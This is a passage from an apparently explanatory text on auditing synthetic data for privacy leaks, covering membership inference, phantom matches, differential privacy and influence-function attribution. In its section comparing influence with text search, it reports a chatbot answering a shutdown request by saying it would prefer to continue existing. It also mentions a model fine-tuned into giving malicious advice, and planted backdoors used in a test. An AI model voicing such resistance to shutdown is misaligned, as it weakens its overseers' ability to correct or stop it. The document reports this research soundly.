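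### Membership inference as evidence about one person

AUC is an average, so a high AUC can hide how reliable an attack is when it flags a record, which is what an investigator most needs to know. Consider two attacks on a group that is half members and half non-members. The first flags 60% of the members and 40% of the non-members. It is right 60% of the time overall, and only 60% of the records it flags are members. The second flags 5% of the members and 0.1% of the non-members. It is right only 52% of the time overall, but 98% of the records it flags are members. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) therefore argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* for judging attacks by how many members they find at a very low rate of false alarms, and showed that most earlier attacks did poorly by that standard.

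*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) also found that attacks on machine-learning models often flag non-members that resemble a real member. Such an attack can show that a model memorised something about a small group without showing whose record it used. An attack that flags the Marlbeck woman might also have flagged a similar patient whose record the hospital had held back.

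An attack can serve as proof only if we know how often it would flag this record had the record not been in training. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody outside the company can know this for a large commercial model, because they would have to retrain it without the record and have neither the full training data nor the means. Researchers have tried to estimate the false-alarm rate from texts written after the model's training ended, but these differ from older texts in other ways, such as the events they mention. A hospital that used next year's patients as its holdout records would make the same mistake.

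The problem disappears if somebody randomised the data before training. Suppose a hospital replaces the last three digits of every income with random ones. To test whether the generator learned from one patient's record, the hospital ranks all 1,000 possible endings by how probable the generator makes them for a patient like her. If her record played no part in training, the random ending in her record will come first with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. In general, the chance that the true value ranks among the top k of m equally likely alternatives is at most k/m. Zhang, Das and colleagues prove this without any assumption about how the model works. A hospital that tests 5,000 patients this way should still expect up to five false alarms.

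*Canaries*, artificial records that an auditor inserts into the training data to see whether they leave a trace, apply the same idea on a larger scale. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) prepared 1,000 canaries, inserted a random half of them 12 times each into a set of film reviews or news articles, and fine-tuned a language model on that set. They then tried to tell, from the model's synthetic text alone, which canaries it had been trained on. They built a simple model of which word follows which in the synthetic text, and compared the probability it assigned to each canary with the probabilities assigned by four reference models.

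With canaries that looked like ordinary text, an attacker who saw only the synthetic text reached an AUC of 0.74 for reviews and 0.68 for news. An attacker who could query the language model's probabilities reached 0.91 and 0.99. A canary had to occur 8 to 16 times as often in training to be as detectable from the synthetic text as from the model.

Canaries made of strange word sequences were the easiest to detect with access to the model, but from the synthetic text alone the attack did little better than guessing on the strangest ones. The model had memorised them, but a prompt for ordinary film reviews did not lead it to reproduce them. On reviews, the best canaries began with 30 ordinary words, which the model might start to write, and continued with 20 unusual ones. An audit that uses only bizarre canaries could therefore miss leaks about ordinary patients.

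Meeus and colleagues also counted how many of each canary's four-word sequences appeared somewhere in the synthetic text. A 50-word canary contains 47 such sequences. On average, 4.9 of them appeared when the canary had been in the training data and 4.1 when it had not, so most of the overlap would have occurred without training on the canary.

### Counting phantom matches

A *phantom match* is an agreement between a synthetic record and a real one that would have occurred even if the real one had not been in the training data. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (Amin, Das and colleagues, 2026) suggests several ways this can happen. The generator may learn a general pattern, such as a common area code, and produce a real phone number by chance. It may be able to produce strings in the right format before it is trained on any of the records. If it contains a language model, that model may have learned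 the person's details from the web. The auditor doesn't need to know which of these happened, because all of them should affect training and holdout records alike.

The procedure needs no canaries and no access to the model.

1. The auditor assigns each real record to training with probability p, here 0.5, and holds back the rest.
2. The auditor lists the *rare features* of the real records, meaning details that belong to only one record in the two halves combined. In the cases below, these are personal details such as names, account numbers and phone numbers, which a Google detection tool picks out.
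3. The generator learns from the training half and produces the synthetic file.
4. The auditor searches the file for each rare feature and counts the matches that belong to training records and those that belong to holdout records.
5. If the training count is higher than chance could reasonably explain, the auditor concludes that the generator drew on the training records.

Step 5 requires a threshold. If the generator's output had nothing to do with its training records, each match would belong to the training half with probability p, as if someone had tossed a coin for it. Let ℓ be the total number of matches, T the number in training, and dᵢ the number that come from record i. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent random amounts can stray from its average, gives the margin

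t = √( ½ × Σ dᵢ² × ln(1/α) ),

where α is the accepted risk of a false alarm. The auditor rejects chance as an explanation if T is at least ℓp + t. Equivalently, one can calculate

p̂ = (T − t) / ℓ,

a cautious lower estimate of the share of matches that belong to training, and check whether it exceeds p.

With α = 0.05, ln(1/α) is 2.996. If every match comes from a different record, Σ dᵢ² equals ℓ. In the Finance case, which has 492 training matches and 271 holdout matches, ℓ is 763 and the margin is √(½ × 763 × 2.996) = 33.8. The threshold is 381.5 + 33.8 = 415.3, and p̂ is (492 − 33.8) / 763 = 0.601. The table gives the same calculation for two other cases, along with the values of p̂ that Amin and colleagues reported.

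| Case | Training matches | Holdout matches | Threshold | p̂, simple formula | p̂, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job postings, rewritten by a language model | 116 | 5 | 74.0 | 0.847 | 0.836 |
| Finance documents, fine-tuned model | 492 | 271 | 415.3 | 0.601 | 0.590 |
| Finance documents, fine-tuned with differential privacy | 15 | 11 | 19.2 | 0.337 | 0.302 |

The job postings came from LinkedIn. Amin and colleagues had told the model that rewrote them to leave out personal details, but the count of 116 to 5 shows that it sometimes left them in. The Finance documents are fictitious, so no real customer was at risk. The excess there is just as hard to attribute to chance, but more than a third of the matches can be identified as phantoms because they belong to records that the model never saw. An auditor without holdout records would have counted 492 leaks. In the third case, the difference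 between 15 and 11 could easily be due to chance.

The reported values are slightly lower than the simple ones because some records supplied more than one match. If one document contributes a name and an account number, both fall in the training half or neither does, so the two matches are weaker evidence than two independent ones. The formula accounts for this by squaring dᵢ. For the job postings, the reported 0.836 implies that Σ dᵢ² was about 147 instead of 121. Thirteen postings with two matches each and 95 with one would give 147. The same calculation gives sums of about 1,168 instead of 763 for the fine-tuned Finance model, and about 34 instead of 26 for the private one.

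This correction can change the test's conclusion. Amin and colleagues also looked for strings of 11 to 20 words that occurred in only one record. In rewritten comments on New York Times articles, they found 1,358 matches with training comments and 10 with holdout comments, but p̂ was only 0.308, so the test did not reject chance. For p̂ to be so low, at least one comment must have supplied more than 400 of the matches. A single copied passage of 58 words could do this, since it contains 435 overlapping strings of 11 to 20 words. A handful of such comments could all have landed in the training half by luck.

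A test result consistent with chance does not show that nothing leaked. For the same rewritten comments, which changed the words of the real ones but kept the substance, Amin and colleagues compared meanings instead of exact words. They converted each text to a list of numbers that represents its content and measured how close each of the most distinctive real comments came to its nearest synthetic one. Using this closeness as a membership score gave an AUC of 0.93.

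Individual pairs found this way still need careful reading. In one of Amin and colleagues' examples of leakage, the training record describes a fictitious childcare worker named Richard Hunt, born in July 1954 to Lance and Gabrielle Hunt. The closest synthetic text also describes a childcare worker named Richard Hunt, but he was born in October 1946 to Jeremy and Laura. The model could have taken the name and occupation from the training record, or it could have combined a common name and an ordinary job by itself. Comparing the two texts cannot show which explanation is correct.

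### From the group to the single match

The counts allow only a probabilistic statement about a single match. In the Finance case, the holdout records had 271 matches, which is the number to expect without training. The training records had 492, so the excess is 221 matches, or 1 − 271/492 = 45% of them. For the job postings, the excess fraction is 1 − 5/116 = 96%.

Epidemiologists face the same problem when a smoker develops lung cancer. Some smokers would have developed it anyway, and nobody can rerun a life without cigarettes. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the *probability of necessity* for such cases. Applied to a synthetic file, it is the probability that a match would have been absent if the real record had been left out, given that the record was in training and the match did appear. They prove that

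probability of necessity ≥ 1 − 1/RR,

where RR, the relative risk, is the probability of a match with the record in training divided by its probability without. With two halves of equal size, RR is about 492/271 = 1.8 for Finance and 116/5 = 23 for the job postings. The right-hand side of the formula is then the excess fraction. So at least 45% of the Finance training matches needed their training record, on average, and at least 96% of those in the job postings did.

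The result depends on *exogeneity*, which here means that training and holdout records do not differ in any way that affects their chance of a match, other than through training itself. A random split guarantees this. If the hospital had trained on its long-term patients and held back the new ones, the long-term patients might have more matches for reasons unrelated to training, such as a larger presence on the web.

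The figure is only a lower bound because adding a record can also prevent matches. In the case of the Marlbeck row, her record quadrupled the probability of the diagnosis, so the relative risk is 4 and the bound is 75%, which matches the three quarters of draws that needed her record. But removing her record might also have changed the diagnoses earlier on the line and shifted the shorter stretch from its place between 0.7310 and 0.7312 to, say, 0.7320–0.73205. None of the original draws would then produce the diagnosis without her record, so the probability of necessity would be 100%, even though the probabilities of the diagnosis with and without her record are unchanged. The bound is exact only under *monotonicity*, the assumption that adding a record never prevents a match that would otherwise have occurred.

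According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often required a relative risk above 2 before assigning responsibility, because the probability of necessity must then exceed one half. The job postings pass this test easily and the Finance documents fall just short. The probability of necessity for a Finance match could still be anywhere from 45% to 100%, so the shortfall does not show that the match was probably a coincidence.

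Chance also affects the counts. A more cautious estimate replaces the observed share of training matches with p̂. This gives 1 − 0.410/0.590 = 31% for Finance and 1 − 0.164/0.836 = 80% for the job postings. For the private model, the raw excess fraction is 1 − 11/15 = 27%, but p̂ is below 0.5, so the data are compatible with no excess.

The excess fraction also averages over different kinds of matches. Suppose that 200 of the 492 Finance matches were account numbers, compared with 10 in the holdout half, and 292 were names, compared with 261 in the holdout half. (This breakdown is invented.) The excess fraction would be 95% for account numbers and 11% for names, and the overall 45% would describe neither. An investigator with a matching account number should therefore count account numbers separately, as long as enough matches remain for a meaningful result. Even then, the result applies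 to account numbers as a group. Measuring the effect of one record requires retraining the model without it or estimating that effect with influence functions.

### Differential privacy as a ceiling

Some generators satisfy *differential privacy*, which guarantees that adding or removing one training record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) shows that this guarantee bounds the size of a causal effect, measured as a relative risk.

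Differential privacy limits how much of a match can be attributed to a record's presence in training. If a match has probability P₁ with the record in training and P₀ without it, ε-differential privacy requires P₁ ≤ e^ε × P₀. The excess fraction, 1 − P₀/P₁, is therefore at most 1 − e^(−ε).

| Epsilon | Largest relative risk | Largest excess fraction | Largest expected share of matches in training, with a 50% split |
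|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 9.5% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 63% | 73% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.995% |

At an epsilon of 0.1, an investigator could not use relative risks to show that a match probably depended on one person's record. At 1 this is possible, and at 10 the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

The ceiling applies to the excess fraction, and it limits the probability of necessity only if monotonicity holds. A generator could in principle change which random numbers lead to which records whenever its training data changes, while keeping every probability the same. Its epsilon would be zero, but almost any particular record would have come out differently without a given person's data.

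Many practical methods give a slightly weaker guarantee, which allows an additional probability δ (delta) on top of the factor e^ε. The largest excess fraction is then 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − δ/P₁). The difference is negligible if the match is much more probable than δ, but there is no useful ceiling if its probability is δ or less.

The private models that Amin and colleagues tested had an epsilon of 10, which allows nearly every match to have depended on its training record. But their matching test found no detectable excess of matches in any of the three datasets. One reason is that epsilon bounds the worst case over all possible training data and outputs, while the test measures what happened to typical records in one file.

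The test was also weak when there were few matches. The Finance file had 26, some of them from the same document, and at least 21 would have had to be training matches for the test to reject chance. That is an excess fraction of 1 − 5/21 = 76%, so the test could have missed a considerable effect. The number of matches is more persuasive. Among the same number of synthetic documents, training matches fell from 492 without privacy protection to 15 with it. Holdout matches also fell, from 271 to 11, which suggests that the private model had learned less about what such documents usually contain, too.

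Amin and colleagues found one sign of leakage from a private model. When they applied the canary method of Meeus and colleagues to their three private models, it gave a small but statistically significant AUC of 0.56 on Panorama+, a set of fictitious personal profiles. Their own test had found no matches in that file.

A person can also contribute more than one record, or share information with someone else in the data. Tschantz and colleagues imagine a mother and son, Ada and Byron, who both take part in a survey about a genetic disease. Ada's genes affect both her answer and her son's, so her disease status can influence the result through two records, and the limit on its effect doubles from ε to 2ε. At ε = 1, this raises the largest excess fraction from 63% to 86%. If Ada declines to take part, Byron's answer still carries information about her, so a synthetic record could match her correctly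 even though nobody collected her data.

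## Estimating how much each training record contributed

Counting matches gives a figure for a whole group of records, such as the 45% for the Finance documents. An investigator who has the generator's weights and training records can estimate, for each record, how much less probable the Marlbeck row would have been without that record.

### The leave-one-out effect

The direct way to find out is to remove the record, train the model again and compare. For a synthetic record s and a training record z, the *leave-one-out effect* is

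effect of removing z = log p(s) after training without z − log p(s) after training with z.

For the real woman from Marlbeck, the effect was −30.7 − (−29.3) = −1.4. The negative sign means that her record made the synthetic row more probable.

*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) traces the measure back to the statisticians Cook and Weisberg, and notes that scoring all N training records requires training N + 1 models. If a hospital has 50,000 records and each training run takes an hour, scoring them all would take more than five years of computing.

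Retraining is also noisy because training starts from random weights and goes through the records in a random order. Two models trained on the same data can therefore give a row different probabilities. In an experiment with a small neural network, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found that removing a single record shifted the model's output so little that the change was detectable only over a very large number of training runs. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) therefore distinguishes between how the training procedure would behave on average without the record and how this particular model would have turned out without it, given the same starting weights and order. Someone with a suspicious record from one particular generator usually wants to know the latter, which requires a stored copy of those random choices.

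### The influence function

An *influence function* estimates the leave-one-out effect without retraining. The idea comes from statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) brought it into machine learning. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) derives the estimate by treating removal as the end of a gradual change in how much a record counts.

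Let L(z, θ) be the training loss of record z, which here is minus the log-probability that a model with weights θ gives it. Training looks for the weights that minimise the average loss over all N records. Now give one record an extra weight ε, so that training minimises

(1/N) Σ L(zⱼ, θ) + ε L(z, θ).

Setting ε to 1/N amounts to adding a second copy of z, and setting it to −1/N removes z. The formula follows in four steps.

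1. At the minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero.
2. If ε changes slightly, the weights have to move to keep the gradient at zero. How far they move depends on the *Hessian* H, the table of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. The result is dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).
3. The target quantity f, here log p(s), changes with the weights according to its own gradient, so df/dε = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).
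4. Removal means ε = −1/N, which gives

effect of removing z ≈ (1/N) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

The gradient ∇L measures how strongly the training record's loss responds to each weight. Multiplying it by H⁻¹ gives a change in the weights, which is large where the training records as a whole barely constrain them. Multiplying that change by the gradient ∇f gives the change in the synthetic record's log-probability.

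Sign conventions differ between papers. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports df/dε for a log-probability, so a record that supports the output gets a positive score. The 2017 paper reports the effect of extra weight on the output's loss, so the same record gets a negative score. Every effect below is the change in the synthetic record's log-probability when a training record is removed, so a minus sign marks a training record that supported the synthetic one.

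### A model small enough to check by hand

Suppose a generator is a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and its only weight is its mean, μ. Training it on the records 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 sets μ to their average, 4. The generator then produces a 9.

The loss for the record 10 is ½(10 − μ)² plus a constant, and its gradient at μ = 4 is 4 − 10 = −6. The second derivative of the average loss is 1, so H⁻¹ is also 1. The log-density of the generated value is −½(9 − μ)² plus a constant, and its gradient is 9 − 4 = 5. The estimated change in that log-density from removing the 10 is therefore (1/5) × 5 × 1 × (−6) = −6.

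Refitting gives the exact answer. Without the 10, the mean is 2.5, and the log-density of 9 falls by ½(6.5² − 5²) = 8.625.

| Record removed | New mean | Estimated effect | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75 | +3 | +3.47 |
| 2 | 4.5 | +2 | +2.38 |
| 3 | 4.25 | +1 | +1.22 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | −6 | −8.625 |

Three of the five records contributed negatively to the 9 because they move the mean away from it. The 4 had no effect, since the mean is 4 with or without it.

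Influence also differs from similarity. In the table, the closest record happens to be the most supportive one, but if the generator had produced a 5, a search for the closest training record would find the 4, which still has no effect. The most distant record would be the 10, and removing it would lower the log-density by 2.625 (1.2 by the formula), because the mean would then lie much further from 5.

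The estimate of −6 understates the exact effect of −8.625 for two reasons. The formula moves the mean by 1.2 instead of 1.5, because it ignores the extra weight that the four remaining records gain. It also treats the log-density as a straight line, although the curve gets steeper as the mean moves. Both errors shrink as the dataset grows. With a thousand copies of each value, removing a single 10 has an estimated effect of −0.006 and an exact effect of −0.006002. But the errors are large again for large groups. Removing all thousand 10s has an exact effect of −8.625, while the thousand estimates add up to −6.

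A large dataset doesn't make the estimate accurate for a one-of-a-kind record. If a generator simply reproduces the frequency of each diagnosis, and k of its N training records have Addison's disease, it produces that diagnosis with probability k/N. For large N, the formula estimates that removing one such patient changes the log-probability of the diagnosis by −1/k, while the exact change is ln((k − 1)/k). With ten patients the two are close, at −0.10 and −0.105. With two patients they are −0.5 and −0.69. With one patient the estimate is −1, but the exact change is minus infinity, because the generator can no longer produce the diagnosis. A neural network would normally leave the diagnosis some probability, as in the Marlbeck example, but the estimate is still least reliable for patients with one-of-a-kind records, whose privacy is most at risk.

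### What changes for neural networks

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it. These assumptions hold for simple models with a convex, or bowl-shaped, loss. In the 2017 paper, estimated and actual effects matched closely for logistic regression on images of handwritten digits.

Neural networks break both assumptions. As *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains, a modern network has many equally good solutions, and training usually stops before it reaches any of them. The loss may then be flat in some directions, so H⁻¹ doesn't exist, or curve downwards, so H⁻¹ no longer describes a minimum. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) adds that the formula treats every stage of training as if it had the same weights and Hessian.

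The usual repair replaces H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation that never has negative curvature, and adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction, which is known as *damping*. The repaired formula always gives a result. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) showed that this result estimates where the finished model would settle if one record counted more or less in training while two penalties held the model back. This is a different quantity from the effect of retraining without the record. One penalty grows as the model's outputs on the training records move away from their present values, and the other grows as the model's weights move away from theirs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that both penalties are zero at the trained weights, so the new problem has a sensible starting point even if training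 never converged.

Damping can greatly shrink the estimated effect of rare records. In the frequency example with 5,000 patients and one case of Addison's disease, the curvature for that diagnosis is about 0.0002. Adding a λ of 0.001 raises it to 0.0012 and shrinks the estimated effect from −1 to −0.17. The estimate for a patient with a common diagnosis would shrink much less, so damping can lower the rare patient's rank.

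Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* that someone who has only the finished model should measure how sensitive it is to a record, not how much the record contributed during training. Their benchmark trains the finished model a little further, with and without the record, and averages the difference over several random training orders. On tables, images and text, plain products of gradients predicted this difference well at first but became less accurate as the further training went on. Influence functions stayed accurate for longer but never matched the best accuracy of the gradient products.

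### Making the calculation affordable

For a model with a billion weights, the Hessian has a billion billion entries. This matrix is too large to store, let alone invert, so every practical method simplifies the calculation.

*Gradient similarity* takes the dot product of the target's gradient and the training record's gradient. It ignores curvature, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose the weights have two directions with curvatures of 4 and 0.25, and the target's gradient is (2, 1). Record A's gradient is (−2, 0) and record B's is (0, −2). The dot products are −4 for A and −2 for B, but dividing by the curvature in each direction gives −1 for A and −8 for B.

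*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which applies the same idea over the course of training. Ideally, TracIn would measure how the loss on the synthetic record changes each time training uses a given real record. In practice, it adds up gradient products at a few saved checkpoints and for selected layers. It does not account for how one step alters later steps. If an early step made the Marlbeck row more probable and later training undid the gain, TracIn still counts the gain.

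*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) shortens each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix, which roughly preserves the products between gradients. It then treats the model's output as a linear function of its weights, which turns the problem into a form of logistic regression. Logistic regression has a more accurate leave-one-out formula, which accounts for the extra weight the remaining records gain when one is removed. (In the normal example, the same correction would divide −6 by 0.8 and give −7.5.) TRAK averages its results over a handful of trained models. On an image task and a language task, it predicted the effects of changing the training data as accurately as a method that trains thousands of models, and ran 100 to 1,000 times faster. It misses any effects that the linear approximation or the shortened gradients don't capture. Like nearly all these methods, it also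 assumes that a group's effect is the sum of its members' effects.

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) simplifies the Hessian by treating the network's layers as independent, so each layer gets its own block. It also assumes that a layer's inputs are unrelated to the gradients at its outputs, so it can build each block from two much smaller matrices, one for the inputs and one for the gradients. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full block would have a trillion entries, while the two small matrices have a million each. EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but corrects the curvature along each one. EK-FAC allowed Grosse and colleagues to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion weights, although they included only the feed-forward layers, not the attention layers.

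Other methods *unroll* training, which means they follow a small change in one record's weight through every update up to the final model. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), this takes account of the learning rate, the optimiser and when the record appeared in training. The paper's method, SOURCE, saves computation by splitting training into segments. As *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes it, SOURCE assumes that within each segment the curvature and the gradients are independent of each other and don't drift.

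MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, computes the derivative exactly by working backwards through the entire training run, with the model's starting weights and the order of the data held fixed. They tested it by removing random sets of 1% of the training data and retraining. For an image classifier, the predicted and actual losses had a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For a language model with two billion weights, the correlation was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC works only if training is smooth, meaning that a small change in a record's weight has a small and steady effect, and many standard training set-ups need adjusting first. Its forecast is also still a straight line, so for the normal distribution it would return −6 rather than −8.625.

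MAGIC needs one more pass through training for each output it explains, which is practical for one suspicious record but not for a file of thousands. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) presents methods that need fewer passes because one pass can measure a weighted mix of several outputs. The methods choose a few informative mixes and use them to approximate the scores for all the outputs, but they lose any information those mixes don't capture.

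Operators can also collect the material during training, which computes gradients anyway and then discards them. Traceprop (Nautiyal, 2026) keeps a compressed gradient for each record, along with K-FAC's small tables. When fine-tuning a model with a billion weights, this added 2.6% to the training time, compared with 10.7% for the best version of a rival tool, LogIX. With 6.9 billion weights, the figures were 11.3% and 27.0%. Traceprop's scores were as good as LogIX's on a small model, the only one small enough for Nautiyal to do the hundreds of retraining runs needed to check. In a separate test with planted backdoors and wrong labels, however, gradient attribution was no better at finding the bad records than measuring the size of each gradient. Traceprop also loses detail through compression, covers only the small added layers of low-rank fine-tuning, and can't be used on a generator trained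 without it.

### Influence compared with a text search

For a language model, f is the log-probability of the generated text, and the candidates are the training documents. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimate that ranking all the training data for a single question would take about as much compute as the original training, so they scored a sample of 5 million documents for two models, one with 7 billion weights and one with 35 billion.

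Ruis and colleagues asked each model 40 factual questions and looked for each answer among the 500 most influential documents. They found it for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. These figures are hard to interpret because the sample was a small part of the training data and the questions were chosen so that each model got half of them wrong. Ruis and colleagues also suggest that answers were found less often for the larger model because its questions were more obscure.

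*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) removed the sampling problem by searching all 365 million passages used to train an 8-billion-weight model. It compared its influence method, TrackStar, with BM25 on about 5,400 facts. BM25 is a standard text search that ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. The last column of the table shows how much one more training step on a retrieved passage raised the finished model's probability of giving the correct answer.

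| Method | Facts with a passage stating them in the top 10 | Mean reciprocal rank | Rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 text search | 84.5% | 0.687 | 0.83% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 0.338 | 2.11% |
| Gradient product, no adjustment for length | 1.5% | 0.003 | 0.04% |

(The reciprocal rank is 1 if the first passage that states the fact comes top, ½ if it comes second, and so on.)

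Text search was clearly better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages changed the model more. Chang and colleagues conclude that a passage can influence an answer without stating it. For example, when the model correctly stated that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top-ranked passage was about a different man, a professor named Alemayehu Mariam. The model may have learned to associate the first name with Ethiopia. A passage can also state a fact but have little influence, because if the model learned a common fact early in training, the passages that state it may produce almost no gradient by the end.

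Ruis and colleagues saw something similar when they asked the models to calculate the slope of a line. The influential documents rarely contained the answer, but many explained how to calculate a slope or gave code for doing so.

This reply is reasonable, but the evidence for it in the table's last column is weaker than it looks. The test favours TrackStar because a single training step changes the answer's probability by an amount that depends mainly on the product of the two gradients, and TrackStar ranks passages by a version of that product. The test also doesn't show what the model would have answered if it had been trained without the passage. Some of the top passages were plainly irrelevant. For the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit, the top passage was an announcement for a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia.

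Gradient methods sometimes outperform text search. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) reports a test in which each method had to find the training examples that expressed a given counterfactual statement. The best gradient method placed 49.9% of them in its top 50, and BM25 placed 34.9%. This may be because a model can learn a made-up fact only from the examples that contain it, while it can pick up a true fact from many places. A patient's private details are like made-up facts in this respect.

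Model size also affects the comparison. When Grosse and colleagues asked a chatbot to consent to being shut down, it replied that it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million weights, the training texts that most influenced this reply merely contained words such as "continue" and "existing". For a model with 52 billion, the most influential text was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, is reluctant to part from its crew. A word search would have found the small model's texts but probably not that scene.

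The study also found that a training text had almost no measured influence unless the words related to the prompt came before the words related to the answer. If table rows behave the same way, a training record that lists the diagnosis before the town could score close to zero for a synthetic row that lists the town first. With a generator such as GReaT, which shuffles the fields, scoring each training record in several field orders would be safer.

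For the Marlbeck row, a text search is a sensible first step because it takes almost no effort and would find the real woman's record immediately. The record's influence score then helps to judge whether it contributed to the synthetic row. A low score doesn't rule that out, because the estimates work poorly for unique records.

### Choosing what to explain

The log-probability of a whole record is a sum over its fields or words, and so is its gradient. Ordinary content can therefore outweigh the detail being investigated. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model that had learned to offer malicious advice. When asked about revenge, the model recommended a weapon and added remarks about identity checks, privacy and free speech. A standard influence function traced the answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food, and the results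 hardly reflected the malice under investigation.

In the Marlbeck row, income contributes more to the log-probability than the diagnosis does. One way to isolate the puzzling field is to compare the row's influence score with that of a near-copy that differs only in that field. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between the two scores an *influence contrast*, and also reports a controlled test of whether influence scores find the right data. These removal effects are invented.

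| Training record removed | Row with Addison's disease | Same row with hypertension | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man from another town who earns £38,417 | −1.6 | −1.6 | 0.0 |
| The real woman from Marlbeck | −1.4 | 0.0 | −1.4 |

The man ranks first when the whole row is scored, because the model learned the income from his record. The contrast cancels his record's effect, since it supports both versions equally. It measures the effect on the odds of Addison's disease against hypertension with every other field fixed, which is much closer to what the investigator wants to know. But the result depends on which near-copy is used. If the woman's record had also made hypertension more probable, the contrast would understate its effect on the diagnosis.

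Some traits are spread across a whole record. A synthetic clinical note might be dismissive of the patient throughout, so swapping a single word couldn't produce a near-copy without that tone. Kowal and colleagues use a *concept vector* for such cases, which is a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait. If a(x) is the list of activations at one layer when the model processes the text x, and v is the concept vector, then v · a(x) measures how strongly the trait is present. They use this number as the target f instead of the log-probability. With the revenge answer as input, the top-ranked training data now concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

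To check the rankings, they fine-tuned a model on four datasets in which half the examples were harmful, such as bad medical advice. They then removed the top-ranked examples and trained again. Removing those chosen by the concept-based target reduced the model's malice more than removing those chosen by the standard one, on all four datasets. (Such interventions don't always succeed. Luo and colleagues got weak and inconsistent results when they deleted influential examples to change how often a model declined to answer.)

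The concept-based target takes as long to compute as the standard one, about 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples. A shortcut that leaves out the gradients and the Hessian takes 57 seconds. It measures only how strongly each training example expresses the trait. This was the best method overall on a public collection of chatbot conversations. Training on the 5% of examples that it rated safest gave a model that followed instructions as well as one trained on the whole collection, with a malice score of 0.8 instead of 2.3 on a scale of 100. But the shortcut sometimes failed completely when the harmful examples were faulty solutions to maths problems, because wrong arithmetic doesn't look malicious even if training on it makes a model more malicious.

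A concept-based score also depends on a vector that someone must choose in advance, and it estimates a training record's effect on the trait, not on the probability of the synthetic record.

All of these targets need a number that the model can compute and differentiate. A GAN doesn't provide a log-probability, so *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks* (2025) fits a separate density model and measures how much a real record changes the likelihood that this model gives to the synthetic rows. Diffusion models provide only a bound on the log-probability, so attribution methods for them have to use a substitute.

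## Tracing records from diffusion models to training data

A diffusion model builds a record over many denoising steps, so calculating the record's exact log-probability for the influence formula takes too much computation. Researchers have tried several substitutes for the log-probability, mostly on images.

### Why the training loss is a poor substitute

The obvious candidate is the training loss. To calculate it for a record x, the program picks a noise level, mixes the record with a random draw n, and has the network estimate n from the mixture:

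mixture = √(1 − b) × x + √b × n, loss = (n − estimate)²,

where b is the share of noise. Suppose the real data have a single numerical field that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best possible network then estimates n as √b times the mixture. The table gives its average loss on an ordinary record, 0.5, and on a rare one, 3, whose probability density is about 79 times lower.

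| Share of noise | Ordinary record (0.5) | Rare record (3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.983 | 1.069 |
| 36% | 0.467 | 2.483 |
| 99% | 0.003 | 0.089 |

At any given noise level, the rare record has the higher loss. But the ordinary record at 1% noise has eleven times the loss of the rare record at 99% noise, so comparing the records at randomly chosen noise levels mostly reflects the difference in levels. The loss also depends on the noise draw, n. At 36% noise, the ordinary record's loss is 0.16 if n is 1 and 0.77 if n is −1.

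*Concept-TRAK* (2025) says that gradients of the standard loss need extensive averaging because the noise n in that loss is random. D-TRAK, a variant of TRAK from *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023), replaces the loss with the squared size of the network's output, which leaves out n. This choice has no theoretical justification, but D-TRAK consistently outperformed TRAK.

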